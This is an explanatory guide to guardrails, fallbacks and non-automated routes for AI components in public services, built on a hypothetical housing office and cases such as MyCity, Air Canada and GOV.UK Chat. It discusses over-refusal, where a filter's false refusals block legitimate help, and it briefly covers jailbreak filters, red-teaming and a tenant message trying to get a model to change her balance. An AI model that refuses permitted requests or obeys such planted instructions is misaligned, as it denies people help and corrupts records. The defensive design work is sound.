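# Guardrails, fallbacks and non-automated alternatives for an AI component

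## What guardrails, fallbacks and non-automated routes do

An AI component is a model that does one job inside a larger service. It may answer questions on a government website, as GOV.UK Chat does in the United Kingdom, or sort benefit claims before a caseworker opens them. Such components make mistakes, receive requests nobody planned for and sometimes stop working, so the organisation running the service needs guardrails, fallbacks and non-automated routes. A guardrail is a check or limit outside the model that restricts what goes in, what comes out or what the model can do. A fallback is what the service does instead when the component fails, a guardrail blocks it or staff switch it off. A non-automated route lets people get the same service or decision from a person, without relying on the model's output.

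An affected person is anyone whose money, rights, health or access to a service depends on an AI system's output, whether or not they use the system themselves. For example, when a model gives a tenant's claim the lowest priority, the tenant has usually not seen the model or how it ranked the claims.

### The model and the service around it

People and many official texts use "model" and "system" loosely. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two often ambiguous. For present-day AI, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts together. Under these definitions,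 a developer's standing instructions for a chatbot and the database the chatbot searches for answers are part of the system, not the model.

The line between a model and the parts added around it can determine who is responsible for a failure. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added around it had elicited the behaviour.

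A better model does not remove the need for guardrails and fallbacks. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on software with machine-learned parts, illustrates this with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve prevents the explosion even if the walls are thin. Accuracy is like the thickness of the walls. It reduces the number of mistakes but not the harm each one does. Some failures also have nothing to do with accuracy. Even the best model is no help during a network outage, and it cannot take account of a payslip that nobody gave it.

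New York City's chatbot for business owners had little to stop its mistakes from reaching the public. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), tests that the newsroom ran with the news site THE CITY in 2024 found the bot suggesting that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and failing to give the correct minimum wage. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. Government chatbots still make mistakes, although models have improved a great deal since 2024. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), a physician asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and got both right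 and wrong answers.

Better evidence that the system around a model matters comes from Airbnb, which rebuilt its customer-support assistant but kept the same class of large model at the centre. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an old design in which one model chose an action and wrote the reply in a single pass. In the new design, the large model picks an action by its identifier from a list, ordinary software checks that the identifier is on the list, and a smaller model then writes the reply. When about 1,000 real conversation turns were replayed through both designs, references to nonexistent actions fell from 2.14% to zero. Airbnb changed prompts and training in the same migration, so not every difference between the two systems comes from the design, but this one does seem to, because the software cannot deliver an action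 that is not on the list. The new system scored lower on style and tone, at 68.5 compared with 76.2.

### The path of one request

In a hypothetical housing-support office, a model handles most requests for help with rent. A tenant writes that her employer has cut her hours and that she cannot pay next month's rent.

Before the message reaches the model, an input check compares it with the component's scope, which is the written list of tasks, inputs, people and actions that the component may handle. The check also looks for anything that should go straight to a person, such as an eviction date this week. Similarly, Airbnb's assistant uses separate detectors to find safety-sensitive content and send it to human staff, regardless of the main model's output. The company set the safety detector to raise too many alarms rather than too few.

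The tenant's message is in scope, so the model reads it together with her rent account and drafts a result saying that she qualifies for a short-term payment. An output check then tests the parts of the draft that software can verify: whether that type of payment exists, whether the amount is within the limit, and whether the cited rule appears in the office's rulebook. If the draft passes, the service acts on it within limits the office has set in advance. For example, the office might let the software issue a small payment but never close a claim.

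Limits on a model's actions can provably give guarantees that checks on its wording cannot always give. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any string of text, and a guard that must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. Such a guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any text, whether it breaks the policy. A perfect guard would itself be that algorithm, since it would give the correct verdict on any text. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for an idealised policy such as "state nothing false", where any guard that stops every forbidden text must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. A rule that names the harmful actions, by contrast, can be enforced exactly by a monitor that sees each action before it happens and can stop it. The office can therefore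 guarantee that its model never closes a claim, but not that it never gives misleading advice. The theorem does not cover how often errors occur in practice, so a guardrail may still be right nearly all the time on ordinary requests.

The notice comes after the action. The tenant's letter states that software made the decision, gives the reason and explains how to contest it, that is, how to ask the office to reconsider and change it. Review is the last step, and it may begin with her objection or with staff rechecking flagged cases. At Airbnb, for example, staff read flagged conversations and contact the customer afterwards. A hand-off, in which a case moves from the component to a person, can happen at any point.

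None of this has to be slow. In Airbnb's live traffic, running the checks and preparing the reply for display took a median of 0.73 seconds, out of 4.79 seconds for the whole turn.

### Four situations, four answers

The tenant's request went smoothly. A design also has to cover the cases that do not.

| Situation | What answers it | What the person should get |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Output check and limits on action | A corrected result, or a hand-off |
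| The request is out of scope | Input check against the written scope | A pointer to the right question or office, or a hand-off |
| The model is unavailable | Fallback | A simpler automated service, a place in a queue, or a person |
| The person contests the result | Review by someone who can change it | A fresh decision, with reasons |

These safeguards do not substitute for one another. An output check is useless in an outage, when there is no output to check, and an outage plan does nothing for a tenant who has been wrongly refused. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, sets separate duties to give notice before a decision, allow for human intervention, plan for the system being unavailable and tell clients how they can challenge the result, so a department could meet any one of them and fail the rest.

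Guardrails also fail. A miss is a harmful or wrong output that a guardrail lets through. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that common filters catch obvious problems, such as hate speech, but let through anything whose harm depends on context, such as plausible but inaccurate financial guidance. The three work for Luminos.AI, an AI-governance company, and so have an interest in this conclusion. Still, the New York voucher answer fits their description fairly well, since it was dangerous without containing a banned word. The output check cannot be the last safeguard because the first person able to spot such a miss is often the person it harms, and that person needs somewhere to report it.

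A check can also break, so the team has to decide in advance whether the service will then fail closed, so that everything stops, or fail open, so that everything passes. If the model itself is failing, teams usually use a circuit breaker, software that stops calling the model for a while and uses the fallback instead. Airbnb's assistant records what triggered each fallback. This separates technical faults, such as timeouts, from cases where no permitted action fitted, which matters because different teams have to fix them.

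A false block, the opposite of a miss, occurs when a guardrail stops a good request or answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter that scores every prompt for harmfulness before it reaches a language model. Without the filter, the model answered 349 of 520 harmful prompts in one test set and 178 of 200 in another. With the filter, it answered 2 and 15. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 of 250 (1.2%) to 27 of 250 (10.8%), and 24 of those 27 came from the filter rather than the model. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection that deliberately includes innocent questions that look risky, so the rate on everyday requests would probably be lower.

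If there is no fallback, the people behind those 24 prompts get a refusal and no other way to get help. That is an annoyance on a shopping site, but someone asking about rent support may miss a payment and get a letter from their landlord.

Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, have long defined a safety filter to include a fallback, so a filter that can only refuse is incomplete by their definition. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a filter with a monitor that scores each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when to intervene. If the score is above zero, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback action replaces it.

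For a chatbot, the safe action can be as modest as suggesting a different question. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about university policy and addresses "dead-end refusals", where a question has a legitimate purpose but contains a term that triggers the filter. When the assistant rejects a question as out of scope, it uses the question's relevant keywords to search for related material that is in scope. If it finds any, it offers the student another way to put the question. This helps a student who used the wrong word, but one whose problem is actually out of scope still needs a person. Microsoft's design pattern for fallbacks allows the substitute to be either a simpler automated method or a person, and lists ways the hand-off tends to fail: it comes too late, the user does not notice it, or the user does not know what to do next.

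### Supervising, reviewing and doing without

"There is a human involved" can describe three quite different jobs, and organisations often run them together.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a human in the loop as an arrangement in which people keep the authority to decide by reviewing and approving actions before the system carries them out. At the housing-support office, this would be a caseworker who reads the model's draft refusals and signs them. Because the caseworker starts from the draft, this can lead to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Amer and colleagues argue that an approval step alone is not responsible oversight, and that those in charge need the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes or suspend the system. A caseworker who clicks through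 drafts under time pressure and cannot stop the queue has very little of these.

Review afterwards happens once a decision has reached the person it affects. The reviewer may have evidence that the model never received, and must be able to change the result, not just explain it. This review is still needed when a human supervises the model. Under the 2023 text of the Canadian directive, a human must make the final decision in higher-impact cases, and the department must still tell clients what recourse they have, so clients can contest a refusal even when a human made it.

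A non-automated route does not use the model at any stage. The tenant phones or walks in, and a caseworker decides from her application and rent account. The 2022 US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for human alternatives like this. Such a route keeps working when the model is down, and it serves people who cannot or will not use the automated channel. An office can easily lose it without anyone noticing if phone staff read out the model's answer or take cases in the order the model ranked them, because the phone line then depends on the model too.

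### The housing-support office in figures

The housing-support office needs numbers to work out how many cases to send to people, how many staff to keep and how an outage would affect the queue. All the numbers used here are invented.

In a busy hour, the office receives 600 requests. The model handles 540 and passes the other 60 to eight caseworkers, who spend six minutes on each. One model output in 100 is harmfully wrong, for example because it would deny a tenant help that the rules allow. The caseworkers err in 3% of the cases they review. On an arbitrary scale of loss, a wrong outcome counts as 100 and a human review as 5. A real office would have to measure all these figures for itself.

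## Deciding what the component may do and how much protection it needs

The housing-support office's figures are based on the assumption that the model should handle 540 of the 600 hourly requests. Somebody has to decide which 540 and write that decision down as the component's scope, precisely enough for a tester to check it.

### Writing the scope

It is best to start with a few hundred recent messages. The team groups them by what each tenant wanted to happen, then decides whether the model may handle each group. The team describes each permitted task with a verb and an object, such as "decide whether a tenant qualifies for a short-term payment". A topic alone, such as "rent", would let the model advise, calculate, promise and refuse without anyone having decided to allow those actions.

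| Part of the scope | Entry for the housing-support office |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Explain the published rules on rent help; decide whether a tenant qualifies for a short-term payment; list missing documents |
| Inputs | The tenant's message, her rent account, payslips from the last three months |
| People | Adult tenants who have an account with the office and write on their own behalf |
| Actions | Send an answer that cites a rule; ask for a document; issue a payment of up to $300 |
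| Exclusions | Any eviction date, violence at home, disputes with a landlord, immigration status, appeals, closing a claim |

The exclusions are worth writing down even though anything missing from the first four rows is already out of scope, because the most likely mistakes involve requests closely related to a permitted task. For example, a tenant who asks about rent help will often ask in the same message whether her landlord can evict her. The team notes beside each exclusion where the request goes instead.

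The component's actions include sending answers, which can make the organisation legally liable. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's own page on the subject, which ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

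The link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada, because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was reliable and another was not. The airline produced neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about how its chatbot worked, so the case is little guide to well-drafted disclaimers or to language models in particular. But it does show that a scope that lets a chatbot "explain refund conditions" also lets it make commitments on the company's behalf. A team that had listed this as an action would have had a reason to compare the chatbot's answers with the policy page, or to limit the chatbot to quoting that page.

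### Turning a topic into a test

The limit "only housing questions" is too vague, because two careful testers would disagree about what it covers. For example, they could disagree about whether it includes a question about a broken boiler, or a request for food vouchers from someone who has spent her food money on rent.

New York City's MyCity chatbot had a limit of this kind. It declined questions by replying that its knowledge was limited to "New York City government topics". The city's Comptroller found that it gave this reply to questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, which are all city government topics. Auditors who asked twice about business trash disposal got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. The question "Any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" got nothing useful, but a tidier version got a detailed reply. Typing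 "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the outcome. The auditors pointed out that people with learning disabilities, or with English as a second language, may suffer most from this.

To make its own limit testable, the housing-support office first defines it by the lists in the scope: a message is in scope if it asks for a listed task and touches no exclusion. Two caseworkers then label several hundred old messages independently. Where they disagree, the team rewrites the rule, because a model can hardly be held to a line that its own staff cannot find. Finally, the team says what must happen to each kind of message and how often:

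- Of 400 in-scope messages, at least 388 get an answer or a hand-off rather than a refusal.
- Of 200 out-of-scope messages, no more than 4 get a substantive answer. The others get the name of the right office or a hand-off.
- All 300 messages that mention an eviction date reach a person.
- Every message runs in several versions, including one in lower case and one with a learner's grammar, and all versions get the same treatment.

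The eviction test uses 300 messages because a model that missed 1% of such messages would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing none of them, assuming the trials are independent. If the model misses none, a miss rate of 1% or more is therefore fairly unlikely, provided that the test messages resemble real ones. Missing none of 30 messages would show very little, since a model with a 1% miss rate would do that about three times in four.

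The requirement must also define the denominator of each percentage. New York's technology office told the Comptroller that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, based on the number of prompts its system recorded. When the auditors divided by the number of questions people asked, the figures for August 2025 were between 84.8% and 92.7%. The two sides also disagreed over user feedback. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 gave it a thumbs down, which is 71% of those who voted and a little over 2% of all questions asked. Neither figure measures accuracy, and using the second as a dissatisfaction rate assumes that everyone who didn't vote was satisfied.

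MyCity's scope also allowed too much. The city launched the chatbot in 2023 to help business owners with rules and regulations, and promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (THE CITY, 2024). Many questions about rules are requests for legal advice. The Markup and THE CITY documented answers stating that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. A narrower scope would have reduced the number of subjects on which the city had to check answers, although it would not have corrected these ones.

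The city instead added disclaimers telling users to double-check the information and not to treat it as legal advice. It also improved some answers and seems to have restricted which questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025, it expanded the chatbot's scope from business to city services in general. The technology office told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani, looking for budget savings, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, the city had replaced it with a notice that the beta test had ended and directed users to NYC.gov.

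### Listing the failures and their owners

Once the team has defined the scope, it can follow a request through the service and ask at each step what happens if the result is wrong, late, missing or duplicated. It can record each answer as a row in a table.

| Failure | Harm | How the office detects it | What happens next | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts a refusal for a tenant who qualifies | Missed rent, perhaps eviction | Caseworker compares the draft with the rent account | Caseworker decides afresh and pays the same day | Head of casework |
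| Answer cites a rule that does not exist | Tenant acts on bad advice | Software looks up the rule before sending | Software blocks the answer and hands off the case | Policy officer |
| Urgent message goes into the ordinary queue | Tenant loses her home before anyone reads it | Search of the queue every hour for dates and court terms | Phone call within the hour | Duty caseworker |
| Service turns away an in-scope request | Tenant gives up | Weekly sample of refusals; tenants who phone soon afterwards | Staff reopen the request under its original date | Service manager |
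| Payment is duplicated or too large | Lost money; a debt for the tenant | Payment software checks the account history | Software holds the payment | Finance officer |
| Model stops responding | Growing queue | Repeated failed calls | Fallback form, then staff | Duty engineer |
| Caseworkers sign drafts without checking them | Errors gain a human signature | Deliberately wrong drafts mixed into the work | Fewer cases per hour, retraining | Head of casework |

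The detection column deserves the most discussion, because writing "tenant complains" in every row would probably leave most harmful outputs undetected. If one output in 100 is harmful, the office produces 5.4 harmful outputs an hour, or about 43 in an eight-hour day. MyCity received 70 ratings for more than 2,200 questions, so users rated roughly 3% of answers. If tenants reported errors at that rate, the office would hear about one or two of the 43. People who have lost money probably complain more readily than people rate a chatbot, but many will not know that anything went wrong. A failure that only the affected person can detect therefore needs either a limit that prevents it or staff who look for it.

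Each row has one owner, who can change whatever failed and, if necessary, have the component switched off. The AI team cannot be that owner because it cannot change the rulebook or hire caseworkers.

### How stakes set the level of protection

A shop that uses a model to suggest curtains needs few of the measures in that table. How much protection a component needs depends on how bad a wrong output would be, how many people it would reach, whether they would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Governments have turned these considerations into rules mainly by setting either a threshold above which a fixed set of duties applies or a scale that adds duties at each higher level.

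The US government uses a threshold to determine which AI is "high-impact". The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, April 2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That covers effects on access to housing, credit, employment and critical government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding on requests for critical federal benefits and access to public housing. An agency can rebut the presumption only in writing, and it must publish a summary of its determination.

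A use can meet the test even if other evidence also counts, because the wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis". A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

For high-impact uses, agencies must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes.
2. Complete an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system and a signature from whoever accepts the risk.
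3. Monitor performance and harmful effects, including any that come from later changes in the system, its data or its use.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Give users and the public a way to send feedback, and use it.

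The fifth practice requires a fail-safe, a mechanism that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a fail-safe can therefore argue that it does not need to add one, which would leave it poorly prepared if a model began rapidly rejecting valid claims.

The threshold has exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular application after finding, in writing, that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must renew the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Pilots are exempt if they are of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in and out where possible. MyCity was a city project and outside these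 rules, but the limit on duration ought to exclude a beta test like MyCity's, which lasted more than two years.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document the seven practices. An agency that cannot bring a high-impact use into compliance must safely discontinue the AI functionality, and it also needs a plan for suspending AI that performs badly. Discontinuing it safely seems to require a working substitute, because switching off the model that handles 90% of a housing office's requests would otherwise create a new harm. Members of the public cannot enforce these requirements, as OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for them.

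#### What the 2025 rules dropped

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. The earlier memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and to tell them how to reach the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. Agencies also had to offer a convenient way to opt out of the AI in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. The opt-out had exceptions for fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations. A chief AI officer could also waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or if opting out would cause the agency undue hardship.

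Both duties are gone, which Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, read as a move away from individual rights and towards managing overall risk. But they find more continuity than change, since the definition of AI, the structure of minimum practices and the duty to stop non-compliant uses all survived. Friedler helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and contributed to M-24-10, and so has an interest in showing that the work lasted, but comparing the texts supports the finding.

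The fail-safe requirement changed less visibly. M-24-10 required agencies to have a fail-safe whenever immediate human intervention was not practicable. M-25-21 instead applies the word "practicable" to the fail-safe itself, so an agency can now be excused from the requirement if a fail-safe is not practicable.

#### When human review takes a use below the threshold

When a caseworker signs every refusal that a model drafts, whether the seven practices apply depends on whether the draft is still a principal basis for the refusal. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, addressed this question for job applications in August 2026. According to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result,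 in which case the official's own review supplies the justification.

If officials in practice ratify what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if an official signs the decision. OPM calls this inquiry "functional, not formal". For résumé screening, the official has to consider the whole application and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. When AI scores candidates and nobody can trace a score to the adopted criteria and the applicant's responses, the score is probably a principal basis for the decision, even if a human certifies it.

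This test is sensible, but agencies will find it easy to pass on paper because they write their own determinations, and OPM supplies model language in a memorandum that also urges them to adopt AI faster. A summary saves the most time when the official does not read the file, but that is also when the use counts as high-impact. A tool that only finds the right page still saves some time, but an agency that reports both large savings and fully independent review should have to explain how it achieved both.

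The housing-support office could check its own practice by giving caseworkers a sample of files without the model's draft. If they refuse far fewer tenants than when they see a draft refusal, the draft is determining many of their decisions.

#### Canada's scale and Europe's delayed duties

Canada scales a department's duties to the score its system receives. As Friedler and Selbst describe the scheme, the department answers a questionnaire about the stakes, the context, the system's abilities and matters such as how reversible a decision is. The resulting score puts the system in one of four tiers, and higher tiers carry heavier requirements for notice, human oversight and approval. An assistant deputy minister can approve a system in the lowest two tiers, while the highest needs approval from the Treasury Board. This avoids the all-or-nothing result of the American test, which depends on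 two words. But mitigation measures can lower the score, so a department can trade one protection against another, which a fixed list does not allow.

The European Union's AI Act also relies on a threshold, called "high-risk". Its *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), this means overseers should understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or override outputs when necessary, and be able to halt the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button. At the housing-support office, a safe state would mean that no payment is half-issued and every open case appears on a caseworker's list.

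Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so a provider may choose another.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act and postponed both. Under the amended Act's *Article 113*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk under Annex I, a list of product-safety laws. A European housing office that buys a system in December 2026 will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it makes sense to include them in the contract.

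### Limits on what the model can do

M-24-10 required agencies to identify the decisions and actions that AI may not take without additional human oversight. M-25-21 more generally requires "suitable" oversight. The list is worth writing even where no rule requires it, because the surest way to prevent a harmful action is to give the model no means of performing it.

Read-only access is the simplest limit. The model can see the rent account, but its login cannot change it. If the model identifies a possible correction, it sends a proposal to separate software or to a caseworker. This protects the record from the model's errors and from a tenant who writes "change my balance to zero" in a message. Read-only access does not prevent bad advice. It also does not stop the model from revealing what it has read, so the office should let it read only the account of the tenant in question.

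The office lets the model issue payments of up to $300, but it also needs to cap total spending. If a fault made the model pay everyone $300, 540 payments an hour would cost $162,000 without any single payment exceeding the limit. Suppose the office normally pays 150 tenants an hour an average of $200 each, or $30,000 in total. An hourly cap of $45,000 would leave room for a busy period and stop the fault after about 17 minutes. The office also needs a monthly cap per tenant, because otherwise the same person could collect $300 every day. When the service reaches a cap, it should pass the remaining cases to staff instead of refusing them, since the tenants at the end of the hour have done nothing wrong.

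A third limit is to let the model take only reversible steps. It may save a draft, ask for a document or put a payment on hold, all of which staff can undo in a minute. A person should handle steps such as closing a claim or telling a landlord that no money is coming. The team should judge reversibility from the tenant's side. A mistaken payment looks reversible in the accounts, but the tenant will have paid it to her landlord by the time the office asks for it back. Staff can reverse a mistaken refusal with one click, but she may have moved out by then.

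### Letting the model grant but not refuse

Under one-sided automation, the model may grant a request by itself, but only a person may refuse it. This is useful because the two possible mistakes harm different people. With the $300 limit, a wrong grant costs the office at most $300, but a tenant can lose her home because of a wrong refusal. Refusals also depend more often on information the model never received, such as a missing payslip, which a person can phone to ask about. The rule is easy to enforce because the software can leave "refuse" off the model's list of actions.

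Official guidance is similar but does not go as far. OPM asks for "particular care" with adverse recommendations, and any flag that would remove a candidate from consideration needs checking against the source documents. OPM also limits reliance on favourable results, since the absence of a flag cannot replace a certification that an official must make.

A dispute in New York shows how much work the rule can create. By October 2025, people had submitted 140,760 childcare applications through the MyCity portal, and 65,369 of them (46%) were ineligible. The Comptroller wanted the portal to check the child's age and the household income automatically. The technology office objected that state law leaves eligibility to the social services authorities, and that simple limits would misjudge some families because there are exceptions for children with special needs and for homelessness. The Comptroller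 replied that the law did not forbid a warning. A warning that mentions the exceptions and lets the family override it seems the better answer. It would prevent some ineligible applications and leave the refusal to a person, though it might still deter a homeless parent who would have qualified.

The main argument against one-sided automation is that it can send staff more cases than they can handle. At six minutes a case, the housing-support office's eight caseworkers can handle 80 cases an hour, and they already receive 60. If the model would have refused 15% of its 540 cases, staff receive another 81, for a total of 141 an hour. Those cases take 14.1 hours of work, so the office needs at least 15 caseworkers. If it keeps eight, 61 more tenants join the backlog each hour, including every tenant the model was wrong about. For a tenant whose rent is due on Friday, a decision in three weeks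 has the same effect as a refusal. The existing staff could keep up only if the model proposed refusing fewer than 4% of its cases, and even then they would have no slack.

Other objections are subtler. Caseworkers who see only proposed refusals may come to expect every file to be bad, and so confirm the model's view more readily. Wrong grants can also hurt tenants if the office later demands the money back. Applicants who learn which wording gets an automatic grant will use it. And the office's figures do not show that people refuse more accurately than the model, since caseworkers err in 3% of the cases they review and the model in 1% of its outputs. The caseworkers may well get harder cases, so the comparison is not fair, but the office should measure both on the same files before claiming that human refusals are safer.

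A team can also break the rule without noticing. Paying $100 to someone entitled to $300 is partly a refusal, and so is asking for the same document a third time or ranking a claim so low that nobody reaches it. In M-25-21, OMB includes cases where an application "silently declines to take an action" among the risks of AI. If the office adopts one-sided automation, "refuse" has to include any outcome worse than what the tenant asked for, and any case that has waited longer than a set number of days.

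The rule that a person must make any refusal is probably right for the housing-support office's short-term payments, provided that the office hires the staff or finds that refusals are rare. Where most applications fail on a plain fact, such as the applicant being a shop when the benefit is for tenants, the rule mainly makes everyone else wait longer.

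## Building checks on what goes in and what comes out

A model whose actions are limited can still misread a message or write a bad answer. Teams add several kinds of checks to catch these mistakes, because each kind misses some that another can catch. GOV.UK Chat is one of the best-documented examples. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the UK government's central digital team, built it to answer questions from the guidance on GOV.UK. GDS has published design decisions, pilot results and much of the code. The decision record *open sourcing govuk chat* explains that GDS kept the prompts private, and any settings that could harm its reputation.

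| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Phone numbers, card numbers, banned words | The same information in another form | Almost none |
| Sorting by intent | Off-topic requests, requests for advice | Messages that ask for two things at once | One short model call |
| Approved sources | Answers from the model's general knowledge | Errors in the sources or in reading them | A search and a longer prompt |
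| Check before generation | Abuse and attempts at misuse | Innocent questions that get wrong answers | From about 0.02 seconds to a full model call |
| Check after generation | Personal data, unwanted advice, bad tone | Plausible errors | Another model call, after the whole answer is ready |
| Fixed output format | Nonexistent actions, amounts over the limit | A valid payment to the wrong tenant | Almost none, unless the model has to try again |
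| Permission check on actions | Actions outside the task | A permitted action taken for a bad reason | Under 0.1 seconds |

### Sorting the question

GOV.UK Chat checks each incoming question against patterns for common types of personal data. For example, according to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, text with an @ in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and 16 digits in a row count as a payment card number. If the software finds a match, it rejects the question before saving it and tells the user.

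Patterns match only the form of the text, so they would not catch a name or a medical history, and they would presumably flag a 16-digit reference number as a card number. GDS accepts that some personal data will reach the model and relies on a later check to keep it out of the answer.

Rejecting messages that contain personal data suits a service that needs none. The housing-support office would do better to mask a tenant's phone number and process the rest of her message. A tenant who writes "call me on" and then her number has done nothing wrong, and she may need help that day.

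GOV.UK Chat also has a question router. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026) describes how a language model reads the question and picks a response strategy from a fixed set, with different strategies for greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer. This keeps the chatbot away from harmful or irrelevant requests, and lets it suggest a next step when it cannot do what the user asked. During the first pilot, some people got no answer because their wording was ambiguous, so GDS had the chatbot ask them what they meant. This is often better than a refusal, since it takes an honest user only a few seconds to reply.

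A router that allows one label per message will mishandle a tenant who asks about rent help and mentions an eviction date. The office should let the model attach several labels and have ordinary software act on the most urgent one.

### Restricting answers to approved sources

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for passages close in meaning to the question and the model writes an answer from them. GDS starts with more than 700,000 pages and removes document types that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. That leaves about 100,000 pages, which it splits by heading into roughly 700,000 passages. The search also favours current and authoritative document types.

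A model told to answer only from official pages may still use what it learned in training. It can also leave out a condition or combine two rules that do not belong together. New York's MyCity chatbot was supposed to draw on official pages, but it told employers they could take their workers' tips. Someone also has to keep the pages up to date, because an outdated page produces an outdated answer with an official link beneath it.

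Where GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a "partial" answer and points to the nearest guidance. GDS would rather the chatbot give a partial answer and state its limits, or give no answer, than mislead the user. If a tenant asks whether she qualifies for a payment and when it will arrive, answering the first question and giving a phone number for the second is better than refusing. She may mistake this for a complete answer, so the chatbot should say which part is missing.

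### Checking before and after the model writes

GOV.UK Chat has one guardrail for questions and another for answers. According to the developer page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, the first fails any question that looks like a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the model into producing something its operators have ruled out. The second checks the finished answer for excluded content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. Each check is an extra call to a language model, so an answered question takes about four calls: one to sort the question, one to check it, one to write the answer and one to check the answer.

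GDS added the output check after red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, exposed problems that the team did not believe it could solve by rewording the model's instructions. The decision record *Output guardrails* (2024) compares three designs:

- **A separate call for each rule** makes it easy to see which rule an answer broke, but it is slower, costs more and uses up the number of calls the supplier allows.
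- **One combined call** is faster and cheaper, but the long prompt might fail, and staff learn less about what went wrong.
- **A specially trained model** might be more accurate, but it needs a large set of examples and retraining when the rules change.

In July 2024, GDS chose the combined call because it had done well in tests and the team had a deadline for a live pilot. The choice was sensible, and the later version recovers much of the lost transparency by returning either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. Staff can therefore see which rules cause the most blocks.

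The 2024 record gives more weight to false blocks than to misses, which it describes as acceptable in a closed pilot. That reasoning does not apply to a service open to the public. An output check is also weaker when the same model writes and checks the answer, because the model may misread a rule the same way both times. Giving the checker the source passages should help, since it can then compare the answer with them instead of judging whether the answer sounds right.

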